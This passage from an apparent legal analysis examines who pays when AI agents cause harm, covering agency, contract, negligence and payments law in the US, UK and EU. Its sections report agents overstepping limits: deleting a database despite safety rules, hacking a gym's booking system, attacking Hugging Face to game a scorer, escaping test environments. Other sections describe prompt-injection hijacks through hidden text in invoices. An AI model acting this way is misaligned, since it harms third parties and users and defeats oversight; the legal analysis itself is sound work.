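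An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could train one copy of a model not to use credentials it finds during shopping and office tasks, leave another copy unchanged, and then put both in a simulated power company where a stray password could shut down the grid. If the trained copy also left that password alone, the small and the severe failures would probably have a common cause, and the case for including small harms would be much stronger. If it improved only on shopping and office tasks, the safety team would know that its fix was narrow. The models would have to believe the simulation was real, because a model that recognised the test might behave well for that reason alone.

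The most direct evidence would come from forecasts. Developers could publish how often each model caused small harms in its first months, along with the number of tasks it performed, and predict which models would later have the more serious incidents. Incidents on the scale of PocketOS or Hugging Face are frequent enough that a few years of records could show whether the predictions were better than guesses based on a model's general ability. Catastrophic failures will hopefully remain too rare to test this way.

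## When must the user or the business running the agent pay?

A harm too small to fall under a developer's safety framework can still lead to a claim for money. The victim will often claim first against the user or the business running the agent, because their name is on the booking, order or email. Whether they have to pay depends mostly on agency, contract and negligence law, much of which predates computers.

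### How the law treats human agents

A human agent acts for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. American courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of agency law by the American Law Institute, a private group of judges, lawyers and professors.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal asked and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for at most $100. An agent who pays $95 for a courier because the $75 postal service has been unreliable probably stays within that authority. An agent who spends $150 does not, and may have to pay the extra $50 personally.

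*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who can't see the principal's private instructions. If the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has authority, the principal has to honour the deal. If a shop puts a man behind the till, it can't cancel a sale he makes on the grounds that it had privately told him not to sell anything. But he can't create the authority just by claiming to have it.

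An employer must also pay for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as careless driving or fraud. The employer pays even if it chose and supervised the employee carefully. Under the Restatement, employees leave the scope of their work when they act independently and don't intend to serve the employer at all. A delivery driver who speeds to finish his round is still within that scope, but he would leave it if he borrowed the van at night to burgle a house. English courts instead ask whether the wrong was closely connected with what the employer had authorised the employee to do.

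### Software as an instrument

The Restatement says that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and a comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned.

Treating an AI agent as a tool is often bad for the user when the agent makes a purchase. A principal can sometimes disown a deal that a human agent had no authority to make, or recover the loss from that agent. The user of a tool can do neither, because a tool has no authority to exceed and no money to repay. For torts, the user is usually better off if the AI agent is treated as a tool rather than an employee, because a tool's owner generally pays only for his own carelessness, whereas an employer pays for the employee's.

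Courts could extend employers' liability for their employees to firms that use software agents. A firm would then pay whenever its agent did harm while pursuing an assigned task, however closely the firm had supervised it. The gym booking would probably fall within the scope of the agent's work, since the agent was trying to get the class its user had asked for. The attack on Hugging Face would be harder to place there, because OpenAI's agents were trying to fool a scorer, which was not OpenAI's purpose.

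The analogy with employment has other difficulties. Vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer, so a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness by software, and whether to compare the agent with a sensible person or with other agents. Consumers also have little in common with employers, who control how their staff work. Someone who subscribes to a bill-paying service is more like a homeowner who hires a plumbing firm, and homeowners don't usually have to pay when a plumber carelessly harms someone else. On that comparison, the business running the agent should pay.

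### Should anyone expect an AI agent to be loyal?

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for solutions. One solution is the API, an interface that lets one program use certain operations of another. If a shop's API has no command for cancelling a stranger's order, an agent that works through it can't cancel one, whereas the threat of a lawsuit can only discourage a human agent from doing so. Desai and Riedl think such controls are arguably stronger than legal ones. Their strength depends on how well other companies build their interfaces. The gym's booking system and PocketOS's hosting company both allowed actions that they should have blocked.

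Desai and Riedl also found that computer scientists had neglected the duty of loyalty in agency law. In an example from their earlier paper, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The agent has kept to the user's limit, and the user may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, so Desai and Riedl want developers to make loyalty part of model training.

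*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, objects that comparing AI agents to legal agents leads consumers to expect a loyalty they won't get. The model's trainer, the company hosting it, the business that adds instructions and the user all influence what the agent does, and they have different interests. Making the agent loyal only to its user would not solve this, because it would then carry out the user's illegal orders too. Some users are not principals at all. A traveller who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent for a flight under $300 is dealing with the airline's representative, however helpful it seems. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* similarly warns, about pricing, that agents receive more of people's trust and data while carrying less responsibility.

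The objection is convincing as advice to consumers but weaker against Desai and Riedl, who want loyalty as a design goal and don't assume it already exists. The anonymous paper also concludes that, if the law needs an agent, the only plausible candidate is the company providing the service, which would be fully responsible for what its software does.

### Contracts that an agent makes

Courts have long held businesses to agreements made through their machines. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had mistakenly reinstated a lapsed car policy, and a US appeals court made the insurer honour it. The judges attributed the mistake to the people who had programmed the computer and fed it information.

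The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, turned this approach into a general rule. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms, and a program can also form one with a person. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", but its drafters explained that they meant a tool. So when a shopping agent orders a dozen eggs for $31.43, the shop can usually hold the user to the price.

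Section 14 allows a contract to be formed even if no human agreed to the deal, but the rest of contract law still applies. Under section 9, an electronic message counts as a person's only if it was that person's act, and a user could argue that an order their agent placed because of a criminal's hidden instruction was not their act. Courts have not settled this. A party can also escape some contracts made by mistake, particularly if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. For example, a court would be unlikely to enforce the price if a customer tricked a vending agent into selling a $100 item for $0.50.

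Section 10 of the Act lets an individual cancel a transaction after making a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the system gave no chance to correct it and the individual reports it promptly. The rule probably doesn't cover a user whose own agent typed 100, because the user made no such mistake. Whether a bank has to refund the payment is a separate question.

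A business and its software supplier can agree on who pays for an agent's errors, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says such agreements "do not bind consumers or regulators" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). A customer can therefore still claim against the business, which then has to recover the money from its supplier.

### Air Canada's chatbot

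In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandparent's funeral and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims of up to C$5,000.

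In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt, a customer, C$812.02, including interest and fees, after its chatbot gave him inaccurate information. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that the information there was accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one page of the site against another.

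No court has to follow the ruling, even in British Columbia. It is a useful example of a business being held liable under ordinary negligence law for its software's output, and it suggests that a judge may have little patience with a company that blames its chatbot. It does not establish how much care is enough, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on what the company told him, and the law does compensate pure economic loss in that situation. The ruling would not help the stranger on the gym's waiting list much, because she had no dealings with the user.

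### A software company as an employer's agent

In the US case *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent is the software company Workday. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them turned him down. He sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. Federal employment law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

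Lin's ruling treated Workday itself as the agent under this theory, although PYMNTS describes the agent as Workday's screening tool. The difference matters because Workday, unlike its tool, is a legal person with duties and assets. The ruling also leaves the employers open to claims, since delegating a decision doesn't end their responsibility for it.

Lin was deciding whether Mobley's claim could proceed, and she did not find that anyone had discriminated. The statutes she was interpreting also mention agents expressly. A victim of fraud or of a hijacked account would usually have no such statute and would have to persuade a court to reach the same result under the general law of agency.

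### What careless use looks like

Where liability isn't automatic, as it is for employers, most victims who have no contract with the user have to show that the user or the business running the agent was careless. The most obvious way to be careless is to give an agent more access than its task needs, for instance by letting a bill-paying agent pay anyone instead of only approved payees.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for such limits. Brinsa (2026), a consultant, notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that PocketOS had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke using a token it could reach. Brinsa argues that an agent's access usually determines how much damage it can do. This doesn't prove that PocketOS was careless, since a court would ask whether the company should have known that the token could delete data.

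A vague order can also be careless, depending on what the agent can do. "Make me lots of money" is harmless when the agent can only suggest ideas, but much riskier when it can hire people and collect payments. In that case, a sensible user would at least ask to see the plan. Ignoring warnings also counts against a user. If the product advises against leaving the agent unattended, or the agent reports that it got past a restriction, a user who carries on will struggle to argue that the next harm was unforeseeable.

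Several parties are often careless at once. Brinsa imagines an employee who asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The employer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software company has set it to send messages without asking. The agent sends out private information. Because the employee's request was harmless, a court would look mainly at the access the employer gave and the approval step the software company left out, and could divide the damages between the two companies.

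A business running an agent can't rely entirely on its users' permission. PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that the injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent was before a federal appeals court. If the injunction stands, websites will have broad power to block agents that their own account holders have authorized.

### Why the duty grows when the harm repeats

A user who could not have foreseen an agent's first error can usually foresee the second. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

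B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose a travel company's sales agent takes $2,000 deposits for holiday homes, and having a clerk confirm that a home is available costs $3. From its tests, the company expects one sale in 1,000 to be for a home that isn't available. The expected loss is $2 per sale, so by Hand's test the company can reasonably skip the check. Then five of the first 500 customers complain that their home was never available. The best estimate of the error rate is now at least 1%, which makes the expected loss at least $20 per sale. Skipping the check is now careless, even if the agent hasn't changed, because the company knows more about how often it errs.

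Courts rarely calculate like this, and English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula. But the example shows why a deployer's duty can grow faster than a user's. Identical copies tend to make identical errors, so a deployer can learn about every copy it runs from one customer's complaint, which the other customers don't hear about. In many US states, a deployer that keeps selling after a run of complaints may also face punitive damages, which courts add to punish a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's rights.

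A careful response involves more than stopping the agent. Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* report about an entrepreneur who used AI to run his online shop. When the software quoted the wrong prices, he honoured them and kept testing it for further errors. Doing both limits customers' losses and gives a business good evidence of reasonable care if a later error leads to a lawsuit.

### Consumers and firms

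Negligence law compares defendants with a reasonable person in their position, and a firm can usually do more than a consumer to prevent harm. The firm can restrict the agent's permissions, read its logs, train staff and collect complaints, while a consumer mostly relies on the product's default settings and can't examine the model. A parent who lets a well-known agent book swimming lessons has probably been careful enough if they read the confirmation, but a company that lets the same agent write to 50,000 customers ought to test it first and assign someone to monitor it.

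Firms are also liable for employees who use agents carelessly at work, and the standard of care is likely to rise. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care considered reasonable today may be considered negligent once industry standards settle. Published warnings, like the one from the Australian Signals Directorate after the gym booking, make it harder for a business to claim it didn't know the risks.

Even a careless user or firm may owe a stranger nothing in negligence if her loss is purely economic and the agent did not mislead her.

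### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI. Without it, a user might have argued that the agent's choice to break into the booking system was an intervening act, like a criminal's, that ended the user's responsibility.

The statute leaves every other defence available, so a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The user in the gym case could argue that he had been careful, that nobody would have expected a booking assistant to hack anything, and that the gym should bear part of the loss because it protected its system badly.

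AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but they may still be able to argue that they had no reason to expect an agent to do what it did. The two arguments are similar, and courts will have to separate them. The foreseeability argument will get weaker as reports of similar incidents accumulate.

### The FTC's view of "rogue" agents

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the US. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the idea that agents act independently of the companies behind them. He said that talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, he said,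 nobody asks what to do about the tool. He saw no need for new laws yet.

Brinsa reports that Ferguson also claimed that audit trails had shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what they had been told. This is too strong, because the agents at Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But Ferguson's legal point doesn't depend on this claim, because a company can be responsible for a tool even when it malfunctions.

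As an FTC commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented from the agency's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. In his view, the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product unlawfully. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which had deceived consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) connects the agency's current approach to the AI Action Plan, in which the government told the agency to review past investigations for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

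The chairman's remarks are not law, but the agency is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation, according to *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (Associated Press, 30 September 2026). Zweifel-Keegan adds that it reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents left their test environments. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, although legal experts doubt that existing US law covers rogue agents.

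Section 5 of the FTC Act is in one way stricter on businesses than fraud law, because a practice can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. A travel company whose agent lies about holiday homes could violate section 5 by accident. But only the FTC can enforce it, so a victim can't sue under it. It also doesn't cover a private person using an agent to book a gym class.

### What the user or business would owe in the four cases

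In the case of the hijacked agent, the user still has to pay the supplier's invoice, because sending money to a criminal doesn't normally settle a debt. The user may have a claim against the deployer if its product would pay any account named in an email, though the terms of service may limit what he can recover. A business that runs its own agent can't blame another company's product settings.

The gym member who asked only for a class was probably not negligent the first time. If he saw that the agent had removed a stranger and let it carry on, he was careless, but the stranger's loss is still small and purely economic. The gym has a better claim than the stranger. He presumably agreed to its booking rules when he joined, and breaking them through a tool does not excuse him. Someone who breaks a contract is usually liable whether or not he was careful.

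The user who gave the careless instruction looks negligent, because he gave an agent the means to take strangers' money without asking how it would earn any. His victims would still have to overcome the rule on pure economic loss. They may do better by claiming their money back. A person who pays under a contract induced by a false statement can usually cancel it and recover the payment, even if the other party didn't know the statement was false. This claim works only against whoever received the money, and only for the amount they received, so it wouldn't cover a victim's other losses.

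The user who ordered the fraud is liable for all of it, even though an agent told the lies. He intended the deception, and fraud law compensates lost money even when there is no injury or property damage.

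## Who bears the loss from a payment the user did not want?

A user whose hijacked agent has paid a criminal still owes his supplier. Suing over $500 would probably cost more than it brought in, so he will usually ask his bank for a refund. Payments law determines whether he gets one.

### A $500 transfer under US law

If the agent sends $500 from the user's personal bank account to an account named in a poisoned invoice, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, Regulation E, apply. Under these rules, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiated it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it.

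The bank has to refund most or all of an unauthorised transfer. In a dispute, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment, and it can't refuse a refund because he was careless. According to the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for these rules, a customer who wrote his PIN on his debit card keeps his protection. A user who forgot to set a spending limit should therefore keep his too.

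The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly he reports it. Under *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), he bears at most $50 if he tells the bank within two business days of learning that his card or code is lost or stolen. If he takes longer, the limit rises to $500, but the extra liability covers only later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. For a single $500 transfer, a late report therefore costs him no more than $50. If the agent made a second $500 transfer on the fifth day, before he had reported the first, he could lose $500 of the $1,000. If he leaves an unauthorised transfer on his statement unreported for more than 60 days, his liability for later transfers that a timely report would have stopped has no cap.

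The $50 and $500 limits refer to the "loss or theft" of an access device (a card, code or other means of access to the account). If a hijacked agent still has the login, the user could argue that the login was not lost or stolen, so neither limit applies and he owes nothing if he reports the transfer in time.

Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. For these accounts, state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code usually put the loss on the business if its bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank and the business had agreed on. A firm whose hijacked agent passed every login check may therefore have no right to a refund.

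### Does handing over the login forfeit the refund?

Under an exception in Regulation E, a customer is "fully liable" when someone he gave access to exceeds their authority, unless he has already told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers (CFPB, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*). If a man lends his sister his debit card to withdraw $100 and she takes $500, the bank owes him nothing.

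An agent that overspends by misreading its instructions is in much the same position as the sister. The user probably bears the loss even though software isn't a person. If the agent runs on a deployer's servers, the deployer is a legal person to whom he gave the login. If he runs the agent on his own computer, the bank can argue that he made the transfer himself, using a tool.

A payment by a hijacked agent is a harder case because a stranger chose the payee. Under the CFPB's official comment, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the customer through fraud or robbery. A bank could argue that the criminal never had the login and only sent an email, and that the payment was made by the agent, which had the login with the user's permission.

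A user whose agent was hijacked by prompt injection can reasonably argue that the resulting payment was unauthorised. CFPB rules define an access device to include any "other means of access" that a customer can use to initiate transfers, and a criminal who can steer the agent arguably has one. The agency's FAQs also treat a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster hacks a customer's phone and sends money from his mobile wallet, even though the customer willingly added his debit card details to it. Prompt injection similarly lets a criminal send money through a payment tool the customer set up himself. Treating the payment as unauthorised seems the better reading, but the CFPB wrote that guidance in 2021 without agents in mind, and a court could distinguish a hacked phone from a deceived program.

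The banking industry disagrees about who will bear these losses. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that customers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, but leaves open who pays when an agent is hijacked. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), the lawyer John Lande expects a large increase in banks' liability. Both could be right if customers end up paying when agents overspend and banks end up paying when agents are hijacked.

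After a first suspicious payment, the user should switch off the agent and also tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission to make transfers. Once the bank knows this, the exception does not cover later transfers.

### What the banks have done

Rather than wait for the courts, four large US banks were turning away agents that used a customer's login in October 2026, though agents could still view accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America intends to keep its restriction until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more.

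In November, banks began rewriting their terms. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the new terms make customers fully liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants. A Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), says Citi's terms go further, so that a customer who gives an outside agent access accepts its acts as his own, even if someone hacks the agent. It lists JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC, Citizens and Wells Fargo among the other banks changing their terms.

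These terms may have less legal effect than they appear to, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives a customer's rights under it. A bank can't use a contract to remove a refund that the Act requires for a hijacked transfer. The terms also change little for overspending, because the customer probably bore that loss already. But a customer who believes the terms may never ask for his money, so even an unenforceable term can save a bank a lot of money.

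PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether these policies are unfair to customers. US regulators had offered little guidance before that. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators and most state regulators had issued nothing specific on agent payments. The CFPB's July agenda contained no major new consumer protections, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Financial services lawyers expect lawsuits to test the existing rules, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

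If the agent pays in cryptocurrency, the user may have nobody to ask for a refund. MacCleery considers a hijacked agent that sends $500 in cryptocurrency and concludes that "probably no one" is liable. That may be correct for a payment from a wallet that no company controls, but it is too pessimistic for an ordinary bank transfer.

### Credit cards and chargebacks

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z govern credit card payments. They cap the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, even if the cardholder reports it late, and the card issuer has to prove that the use was authorised. But the exception to this protection is broader than for bank transfers, because it covers anyone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. An overspending agent probably has apparent authority, since the shop sees a valid payment token that the cardholder set up.

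If a criminal hijacks the agent, the issuer has a weaker case. A criminal can't create apparent authority by trickery, though the issuer could argue that the cardholder created it by giving the agent the token. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear at best how these rules apply to agents. The card networks' own rules protect cardholders more than the law does, with zero liability for unauthorised transactions, but someone still has to decide whether a hijacked agent's payment counts as one.

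Card users can also ask for a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back through the shop's bank, usually at the shop's expense. This works well if goods never arrive or don't match their description. It doesn't fit the case of the agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered at the advertised price. A chargeback would move the loss to a shop that did nothing wrong.

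At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney suggested that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports. The suggestion has some appeal because neither the bank nor the shop can normally see what the user asked for, but it is one official's view and no payment rule requires it.

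### The rule on errors in automated dealings

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a seller's program, but it probably doesn't protect a user whose own agent makes the mistake. Even if it did, the user could cancel only if he took reasonable steps to return what he received and had not benefited from it. He would also often lose the right to cancel because his agent had clicked through the seller's confirmation page, which gave a chance to correct the error.

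Another part of section 10 may help the user more. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. For example, a deployer and a shop could agree that the shop must check unusually large orders with the user. If the shop skipped the check, the user would have a better case for cancelling, provided the agreement covered him.

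### Refunds in the UK

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require a bank to promptly refund a payment to which the customer did not consent. Since October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Consumers, charities and very small businesses can recover up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally.

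Neither route may cover a payment made by a hijacked agent. In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, Arzu Abbasova of RUSI, a defence and security think tank, imagines a small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent use a criminal's bank details. The bank can argue that the business consented in advance by letting the agent pay invoices. If so, the business needs the second route, but those rules require the criminal to have deceived "a consumer", and in this case the criminal deceived a program.

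Each objection can be answered. Permission to pay known suppliers at verified accounts doesn't cover paying whoever an invoice names, so the bank's argument is much stronger against a user who let the agent choose the payees. And a criminal who deceives the tool a business relies on has, in effect, deceived the business. It would be odd if a customer lost both protections because he was too involved to count as robbed but not involved enough to count as deceived. A short amendment extending the definition to software acting for a customer would close this gap.

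The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution of payments, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November it published guidance for firms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that initiate transactions, move money or borrow at speed and scale. Some providers may need FCA authorisation before they launch.

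### Refunds in the EU

Under the EU's current law, the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if someone stole or misused his card or login, and the whole loss if he was grossly negligent. A bank could argue that giving an agent an unrestricted login was gross negligence, an argument that US law doesn't allow for personal accounts.

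Before an online transfer, EU banks must also usually ask for two proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint, and show the customer the amount and the payee. A €500 transfer to a new payee would normally trigger this check, so the agent would have to involve its user. If the user approved the transfer to the criminal's account without reading the screen, he probably authorised it. If the bank skipped a required check, he generally owes nothing for an unauthorised payment.

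The directive gives customers no general right to a refund for a payment they were tricked into authorising. The incoming Payment Services Regulation, on which EU negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, adds a refund for consumers deceived by a criminal posing as their bank. This refund would not cover a poisoned invoice from a fake supplier. The regulation also makes banks liable if they fail to use required fraud controls. That may help more, because the controls apply whether the criminal deceives a person or a program.

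Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account before a transfer. A mismatch warning could stop the hijacked payment, but only if it reaches the user, because an agent that receives it might continue with the payment.

Consumers in the EU and the UK have a simpler remedy for most mistaken online purchases. They can cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, whether they or their agents placed the order. This right doesn't cover food that spoils quickly or hotel rooms booked for particular dates.

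### Recording what the user agreed to

A bank can see what an agent spent but usually not what the user authorised. In 2025, card networks and technology firms began building systems to record that authorisation. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, uses "mandates", statements the user signs with a cryptographic key. A user who is present at the purchase signs the exact basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy later signs the conditions in advance, such as running shoes for under $120.

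Visa and Mastercard issue payment tokens for agents so that a network can recognise an agent's purchase and check it against limits. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed a protocol whose tokens work only at a particular seller and up to a maximum amount. Such a token can prevent an overspend, which a signed record alone can only prove afterwards.

A mandate can also count against the user. If he signed one for "running shoes under $120" and the agent bought a pair he disliked for $119, the record would show that he agreed to the purchase. If the agent spent $200, the record would help him claim against the deployer, but his bank could still argue under Regulation E that he had given the agent access. A mandate that names the payee gives the best protection against hijacking, because the criminal's account would not match it.

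These records change what people can prove, but they don't by themselves change who pays. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association was still urging the industry to consider private rules that would bind developers, shops and banks. It also worried that agents looking for lower fees would move payments to new systems that may not offer chargebacks or zero liability, such as those based on stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value).

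### The AI AGENT Act

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill that would let users appoint an AI agent to shop or manage accounts for them, and would require large online platforms to admit the agent on the same terms as a person. His office's summary of the bill, *AI AGENT Act*, describes a duty of loyalty to the user and an FTC-run register of trusted agents.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, agents would connect through a separate interface instead of logging in as the user. Their providers would have to follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records. Users could not waive these duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register and seek civil penalties.

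The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when a properly registered agent does something its user never authorised. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than he expected. The bill has no rule for dividing that cost between the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider, and none for prompt injection. It also doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user. Penalising a careless provider wouldn't necessarily get the customer a refund.

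This gap is serious because the bill would let agents into more places where they can spend money. The duties could still help indirectly, since an audit record would show whether the agent misread its user or obeyed a criminal. The bill was pending in a Senate committee, and a senator will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The table shows who is likely to bear the first loss, before anyone makes a claim against the agent's developer or deployer.

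| What went wrong | US personal bank account | US credit card | UK or EU personal bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken purchase: the wrong item, within the spending limit | User | User, unless the seller also failed to deliver what the agent ordered | User, who can often return the item within 14 days |
| Hijacked transfer: a criminal chose the payee | Unsettled, but the bank has the weaker argument | Unsettled, but network rules may protect the user | Unsettled, and the user's position is weaker if he let the agent choose payees or approved the payment |
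| Overspend: the agent exceeded its limit | User | Probably the user | Probably the user |

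## When must the developer pay?

A victim who gets nothing from the user or the bank may seek compensation from the developer that trained the model. It usually has more money than anyone else involved, and it may be the only party that could have changed how the model behaves. But the stranger on the gym's waiting list had no contract with Anthropic, and people defrauded by a sales agent may not know whose model it runs on. Such victims mostly have to rely on negligence or product liability.

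### A negligence claim against a developer

Suppose a small firm's agent gets a login error, finds a password in an old file and uses it to wipe another company's database. That company sues the model's developer.

The claimant first has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care. This is easy in the United States when the harm is physical. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the American Law Institute's rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. English courts extend duties case by case, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that they are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people. This favours the developers of general-purpose models, whose possible victims include almost everyone. The developer of a tool that reads medical scans could harm a more clearly defined group, and may owe patients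 a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot.

The claimant must next show breach, which means that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The developer may never have tested whether the model uses passwords it comes across. It may have found the problem and released the model anyway, or ignored complaints after release. A rival's results can help the claimant. In PromptArmor's test, planted attacks succeeded far more often against Grok 4.5 than against Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that a much safer model was possible. But reasonable care does not require a developer to make the best product on the market.

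The claimant must then prove factual causation. If a safeguard would have cut the rate of harm from r₀ to r₁, and it never causes harm itself, the chance that it would have prevented a particular harm is

1 − r₁/r₀

In Anthropic's coding test, scanning for planted instructions cut the attack success rate from 56.9% to 12.8%. If a developer carelessly left out a safeguard that effective and an attack succeeded, there is about a 78% chance that the safeguard would have stopped it, which is well above "more likely than not." If a safeguard cut the rate from 10% to 6%, that chance would be only 40%, so no single victim could prove causation this way, even though the safeguard would have prevented four in ten successful attacks.

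English courts sometimes relax this requirement. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the principle of material contribution, which can apply when several careless parties add to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. For instance, agents built on five developers' models might overload a small shop's website, when any four of the five groups would have been enough to crash it. Each developer could argue that the site would have crashed without its agents, but under the principle none of the five could avoid liability on that ground.

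Finally, a claimant generally needs to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

Much therefore depends on how broadly a judge describes the kind of harm. Probably nobody at Anthropic could have predicted that an agent would find a cancellation flaw in a particular gym's booking system. If the judge describes the harm as an agent getting around a restriction to finish its task, it is easier to foresee, because developers have published examples themselves. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system's autonomy protects the people behind it from liability by making it harder to tell what they could have foreseen. They wrote this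 in March 2026, before the PocketOS deletion, the Hugging Face attack and the gym booking made such behaviour easier to foresee.

### Why stolen money is hard to recover

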